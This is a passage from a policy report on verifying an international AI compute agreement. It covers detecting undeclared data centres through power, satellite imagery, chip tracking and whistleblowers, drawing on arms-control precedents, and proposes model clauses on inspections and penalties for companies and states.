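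17. **Random checks.** After it holds the commitments, the receiving body may choose up to 60 segments of a run at random and repeat them in the secured room.
18. **Accounting.** Each year, a developer that has made a declaration shall account for the time of all its AI chips. Power readings shall support any claim that chips were idle. Unexplained time shall not exceed 35 million standard chip-hours.
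19. **Tolerance.** An annex shall state how far a repeated segment may differ from the original. The parties shall set the figure by testing runs that both know to be honest. The receiving body shall repeat a failed check before recording it.
20. **Phasing.** Paragraph 17 shall apply once the parties have approved a trusted cluster. Until then, the receiving body shall rely on documents, suppliers' reports and power readings.

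Approving the cluster could take years. American inspectors in Shanghai would want to bring their own machines, which would put 5,000 advanced American chips in China, and US export controls exist to prevent that. The US government would have to either license and guard the shipment or agree to use Chinese chips to check Chinese developers.

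## Finding unreported computing and responding to breaches

A developer could pass all of those checks on its declared chips in California while training a second model in a building the receiving body didn't know about. To find out, the receiving body would have to spot the building, notice that chips were missing, or hear from somebody who worked there.

### How big a hidden site has to be

The table uses the invented developer's chips at 40% utilisation, and the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed for the California run.

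| Chips at the site | Power | Time to do 10^26 FLOP | Time to do 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 8 years | 9.5 months |
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 79 years | 8 years |

If the reporting threshold is 10^26 FLOP, a single site with 1,000 chips hardly matters, because competitors would overtake its model years before it was finished. At 10^25, the same site could do a reportable run in under a year. A lower threshold therefore means looking for much smaller buildings, which are harder to find.

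### The power drawn by 100,000 chips

An H100 uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts. The rest of each server, the network and the cooling roughly double that:

100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140 MW.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report, estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, which would put the site's total at 120 megawatts instead of 140. They equate 6 megawatts with the consumption of about 5,500 American homes. At that rate, a 140-megawatt site uses as much electricity as about 128,000 homes.

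A power supply of that size needs high-voltage lines and a substation. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, which large cooling equipment must expel from the building, where infrared cameras can detect it. Scher and colleagues point out that even public satellite images show the transmission lines feeding aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need similar amounts of power. Burying a line takes a long time, and the digging is also visible.

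A verifier could check each candidate site. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, though this probably misses some, particularly in China. The verifier would also have to rule out other heavy users of electricity, and Scher and colleagues suggest visiting smelters to make sure nobody has converted one into a data centre. Electricity bills would be more precise than images, but the utility would have to hand them over, and China's main grid operator is state-owned.

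Such a site also gets easier to hide every year because chips do more computing per watt. Scher and Thiergart put the improvement at about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, the same computing would need only about 34 megawatts after three years.

### Many small sites

Searching for unreported sites with only 100 chips is hopeless. There are an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and hospitals, hotels, cold stores and supermarkets draw similar amounts of power around the clock. *How to Catch a GPU* finds nothing in the power use of such a small site that would let an outside observer identify it.

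Mid-sized data centres are the difficult cases. Developers are getting better at distributed training, in which several data centres work on one model. Scher and Thiergart consider 20 sites of 5,000 chips each, and each site would draw about 7 megawatts on the figures used here. If distributing the work made the run 30% longer, as they assume for illustration, the 20 sites would reach 10^26 FLOP in 38 days instead of 29. A government determined to cheat could easily accept that delay. Scher and Thiergart think searching for data centres might work if only sites above 50,000 chips mattered, but they wouldn't make it the main part of a verification system.

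### Following the chips

One proposal favors tracking the chips, since fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) later offered a speculative guess that about three factories make the central component of nearly all of them. Inspectors at those factories could count what leaves, and sellers' reports would cover most of the chips' movement after that.

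The receiving body could then compare deliveries with declarations. Suppose sellers report delivering a million chips to a country over three years, and companies there declare 930,000 and can prove that they scrapped another 20,000. That leaves 50,000 chips unaccounted for, enough to do 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. But a 5% error in the sales records, from resales or double counting, would produce the same gap, so the gap is a reason to ask questions but doesn't show where to look.

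The method works better for future chips than for existing ones. Companies bought millions of chips before any agreement existed, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the low figure equals the hypothetical developer's whole cluster. China also makes its own AI chips, so foreign inspectors would have to count the output of Chinese factories. Beijing might well refuse, because American officials would want that number for reasons unrelated to the agreement.

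### People who would know

A hidden training run of this size takes a lot of people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in OpenAI's GPT-4 paper, 529 in Meta's Llama 3 paper and 1,254 in Google's Gemini paper. Those lists probably leave out the builders, maintenance crews, suppliers and accountants who would also know about an undeclared data centre.

If 500 people knew about unreported computing, and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99^500, or over 99%. With 50 people it falls to about 40%. The chances aren't independent in practice, because a government would choose people for their loyalty and watch them. Fewer people will know if AI systems take over more of the engineering.

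An anonymous phone line is little use to an engineer whose phone and computer the state monitors. Baker and colleagues propose that the developer regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier controls. If all visits last the same time, the developer can't tell from their length who talked. An employee could use a supervised computer to read the parts of the declaration about their own work and say whether they match what they remember. For example, an engineer who used 20,000 chips in March would notice if the developer had declared only 5,000.

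Interviews can also expose people who are hiding something, because a group telling a false story has to keep its details consistent. They work poorly against a well-prepared group. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

Financial rewards might persuade some people to report undisclosed computing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, with each typically receiving 10% to 30% of the fines their tips helped collect. Rewards also attract false accusations, so the receiving body should pay only when it can confirm a report independently.

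The law is a more immediate obstacle. The main American trade-secrets statute protects employees who report a suspected crime in confidence to a government official in the United States or to a lawyer, but not those who go to an international body. In China, the same report could count as leaking a state secret. Paragraph 15 of the model clauses would add to the legal risk by making it a crime to disclose a company's records, so it needs an exception for these reports.

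### What intelligence agencies can add

Governments would look for hidden sites whether or not an agreement required it. They can intercept communications, recruit insiders and break into computers. An international inspectorate could not do these things without alarming its own members. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies.

Scher and colleagues borrow a rule from Cold War arms control, under which each side promises not to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of observation or deliberately hide things from them. The rule would be worth copying, but it doesn't make espionage legal inside the other country, and a spy who gained access to a developer's records might well steal the model too.

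An intelligence agency can have strong evidence of unreported computing and still fail to convince anyone else, because it will not explain how it got that evidence. Smaller countries would mostly have to trust that the United States and China were monitoring each other.

The middle column below gives the size, in H100s, of the smallest site at which Scher and colleagues rate each method "very useful" for checks between countries. These ratings are their judgement and don't come from field tests.

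| Method | Smallest site | How sure a finding is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | 16 chips | Good evidence that chips are missing, none about where they are |
| Satellite and aerial images | 10,000 chips | Good evidence of a large site, weak evidence of what is inside |
| Power use | 10,000 chips | Shows an unusual load that may have another cause |
| Inspections | 100 chips | Close to certain, if inspectors go to the right building in time |
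| Whistleblowers | 16 chips | Varies with the person, but inspectors can check the details |
| Staff interviews | None; "somewhat useful" at every size down to 16 chips | Weak alone, useful for choosing where to look |
| National intelligence | Not rated as a whole | Sometimes strong, but hard to show to others |

Baker and colleagues treat inspections and satellite images only as supplements, because someone must first identify the building and a careful government could disguise it. But disguising it requires more contractors and more secrecy, which increases the number of people who might reveal it.

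### Asking before accusing

Most discrepancies will have ordinary explanations, so the response should start with a request for clarification. Under the MIRI draft, a government would have to acknowledge a request within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days. In October 2021, 45 governments used the convention's clarification procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within the deadline, but largely with its own questions.

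An honest company might use the wrong peak speed for its chips or leave out a subsidiary, and it will be slower to admit the mistake if that brings a fine. Companies that correct a declaration before anyone asks about it should therefore not be fined. If the same leniency applied to corrections made after a question, a dishonest company could underreport and wait to see whether anyone noticed.

The Montreal Protocol treats late reports mainly as a sign that a government needs help. Each party has to send data on ozone-depleting chemicals within nine months of the end of the year. If data are missing, the secretariat writes to the government, and if it gets no satisfactory answer within three months, it refers the matter to a committee of ten parties. The list of possible measures starts with assistance, including help with collecting and reporting data, followed by formal cautions and then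 the suspension of rights under the treaty, such as trade in the chemicals. A government can also report itself. Russia warned in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending production, received foreign money to close its factories, and stopped producing in 2000.

This would suit a small country whose new national authority has three employees and doesn't know how to count chip-hours. It would do little about the United States or China, which have enough staff and whose delays would be deliberate. Three months is also too long, since the hypothetical developer's entire run takes 90 days.

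### Sending inspectors to an undeclared site

If the answers don't explain the discrepancy, inspectors have to visit the suspected sites. The best-known attempt to do this was in North Korea in 1993. North Korea had told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the agency's samples suggested that it had done so several times. American satellite images showed two undeclared sites that might hold waste from this work. On 9 February the agency's head, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and on 12 March announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board found it in non-compliance on 1 April and referred the case to the Security Council.

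The detection had worked, but the special inspections never took place. North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, withdrew for good in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Even the quick part of the response took 51 days, long enough for the hypothetical developer's chips to perform about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention can take place anywhere on a member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. As of the 2021 review that Baker and colleagues cite, no member had ever requested one. A request is a public accusation, and the government making it may have to reveal its intelligence sources, looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and can expect a request in return.

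The MIRI draft would require access within 24 hours and allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, but only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so each could block any inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule for approving challenge inspections.

Random visits would be less confrontational because they require no accusation. If inspectors visited 50 of the world's data centres above 10 megawatts each year, they would cover between 4% and 15% of them, depending on how many exist.

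Short notice matters less for finding chips than for preserving logs. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a government keep inspectors out of a challenged site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country, long enough to wipe a log. But 100,000 chips fill about 12,500 servers, weighing some 1,600 tonnes. Under the MIRI draft, officials could watch the site in the meantime and search vehicles leaving it.

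### When a state answers for its company

If the inspectors find an undeclared run in Shanghai, whether China has broken the agreement depends on what its government did. The usual reference is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under these articles, a state isn't generally responsible for what private people do, but it is responsible if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if it adopts their conduct as its own. China would therefore be responsible if a ministry told the developer to leave the run out, but not merely because the state owned the developer.

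A government can also be at fault for failing to meet its own obligations. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice found that Iran had broken its duty to protect the embassy, even though the initial attack was not Iran's act. The court also held Iran responsible for the occupation once the government had endorsed it.

How much of this a drafter needs depends on the treaty's wording. Under paragraph 1 of the model clauses, a state must require declarations by law and set a penalty that deters. If the United States does both and prosecutes a developer that lied, it has complied, even though the other parties received a false figure. If the treaty instead said that each state "shall declare" every covered run, a false figure would put the state in breach however hard it had tried to prevent one. That would give governments a stronger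 reason to watch their companies, but a government put in breach by one dishonest developer might respond by defending the developer. The model clause is probably the better choice.

### Penalties for companies

The EU AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of turnover or €15 million also applies when a developer breaches its duties under the Act or refuses to give the Commission access to a model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the company and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

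The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, including start-ups that have raised a great deal of money and sold very little. The maximum fine for such a company would be a small fraction of the $140 million it costs to rent the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

Even a large fine may not deter a company that doesn't expect to be caught. If a developer with a turnover of $20 billion thinks it has a 25% chance of being found out, the $600 million maximum fine has an expected cost of $150 million, and hiding a run might be worth more than that. A fine tied to the size of the undeclared run would work better for both start-ups and large firms. Making executives personally liable, with the possibility of prison, also helps because a company can't budget for that as it can for a fine.

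Baker and colleagues propose that, in extreme cases, the verifier could demand that a suspect switch off some or all of its clusters during an investigation. For 100,000 chips at two dollars an hour each, that would cost $4.8 million a day, and an innocent company would want compensation.

### Penalties for states

Treaty bodies have few penalties that a large country would fear. In April 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights because it had used chemical weapons and failed to declare its programme fully. Serious cases can go to the Security Council, where the United States and China would each veto any measure against itself.

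The remaining penalty is for one state to stop reporting when the other does. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and over the following months the United States stopped sending data and notifications in return. The response was lawful and proportionate, but it left both sides knowing less about each other's nuclear weapons. Under a compute agreement, responding to a missing declaration in the same way would end declarations from both sides.

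The MIRI draft allows sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against a state that is developing superintelligence. An agreement that only requires reports does not need these measures.

### Withholding chips

Several of the proposals for certifying countries rely on denying advanced chips to a country or company, which seems a natural sanction for a breach involving compute. It would become a serious handicap over time but wouldn't stop the work at once, because a developer with 100,000 chips can go on using them. The price of a given amount of computing falls by a factor of about 1.3 a year, according to Scher and Thiergart, so a company cut off for three years would pay about 2.2 times as much for its computing as rivals with new chips.

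The strongest objection to withholding chips as a penalty is that, in practice, Washington and a few allies would decide when to do it, and nobody could do the same to the United States. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips. TSMC makes them mainly in Taiwan, with machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and American export rules reach all three companies. A government that agreed to this penalty would give its main supplier a treaty-based reason to cut it off.

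Supporters can reply that the United States already has the power to withhold chips and uses it unilaterally, as the remote-access rule of November 2026 shows. An agreement could limit that power by requiring chip-producing states to sell to any country that reports properly, and to stop only after an independent finding of a breach. This would benefit most importing countries, but the United States has little reason to accept it, particularly for China. The threat of losing access to chips would also have little effect on China, which already mostly can't buy them.

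Scher and colleagues mention more drastic options, such as kill switches that would let each government permanently shut off the other's clusters, or chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep running. Baker and colleagues urge caution with any device that can enforce an agreement as well as check compliance, and would require more than one party to approve its use. Distrust of such devices is already high. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip it sold there, which Nvidia denied installing.

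Withholding chips makes most sense against a single company or a small country that shelters undeclared clusters, but it can't make the two largest parties to an agreement comply.

### Clauses on detection and breach

These provisions continue the model clauses. They assume that enough countries have joined for votes to mean something.

21. **Whistleblowers.** Anyone may report a suspected breach in confidence to the receiving body, despite any contract, secrecy law or paragraph 15. Each party shall forbid retaliation.
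22. **Questions.** A party shall answer a question from the receiving body within 10 days. A company that corrects a declaration before anyone asks about it shall pay no fine.
23. **Random visits.** The receiving body may visit up to 20 data centres a year in each party's territory, drawn at random from those above 10 megawatts.
24. **Special inspections.** Any party may request an inspection of a suspected site. It shall go ahead unless three-quarters of the parties vote against it within 24 hours. The two parties concerned shall not vote.
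25. **Company penalties.** The maximum fine for an undeclared run shall be at least 3% of worldwide turnover or twice the rental value of its chip-hours, whichever is higher. No party shall allow the sale of AI chips to the company until it has filed.
26. **State breaches.** A party breaches the agreement if it fails to pass or enforce the required laws, or directs a company to evade them. The parties may offer help, issue a caution, or suspend its vote and its access to others' yearly totals.

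Suppose the run that a California developer split among Norway, Canada and Japan starts on 1 January, uses 1.2 million chip-hours a day, and ends on 30 May. By 31 March the Norwegian and Canadian providers have together supplied 108 million chip-hours, well over the trigger of 70 million. If providers file within 30 days of the end of the quarter, the receiving body can add up the reports on 30 April and question the United States the next day. The answer is due on 11 May. If it is unsatisfactory, the 19 days left in the run are probably too few to get a warrant and read the logs.

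The fine would still be $720 million, twice the rental value of 180 million chip-hours. Monthly reports would give officials more time, though providers would have to file three times as often. The total passes 70 million chip-hours on 28 February, so the receiving body would know by 30 March, two months before the run ended.
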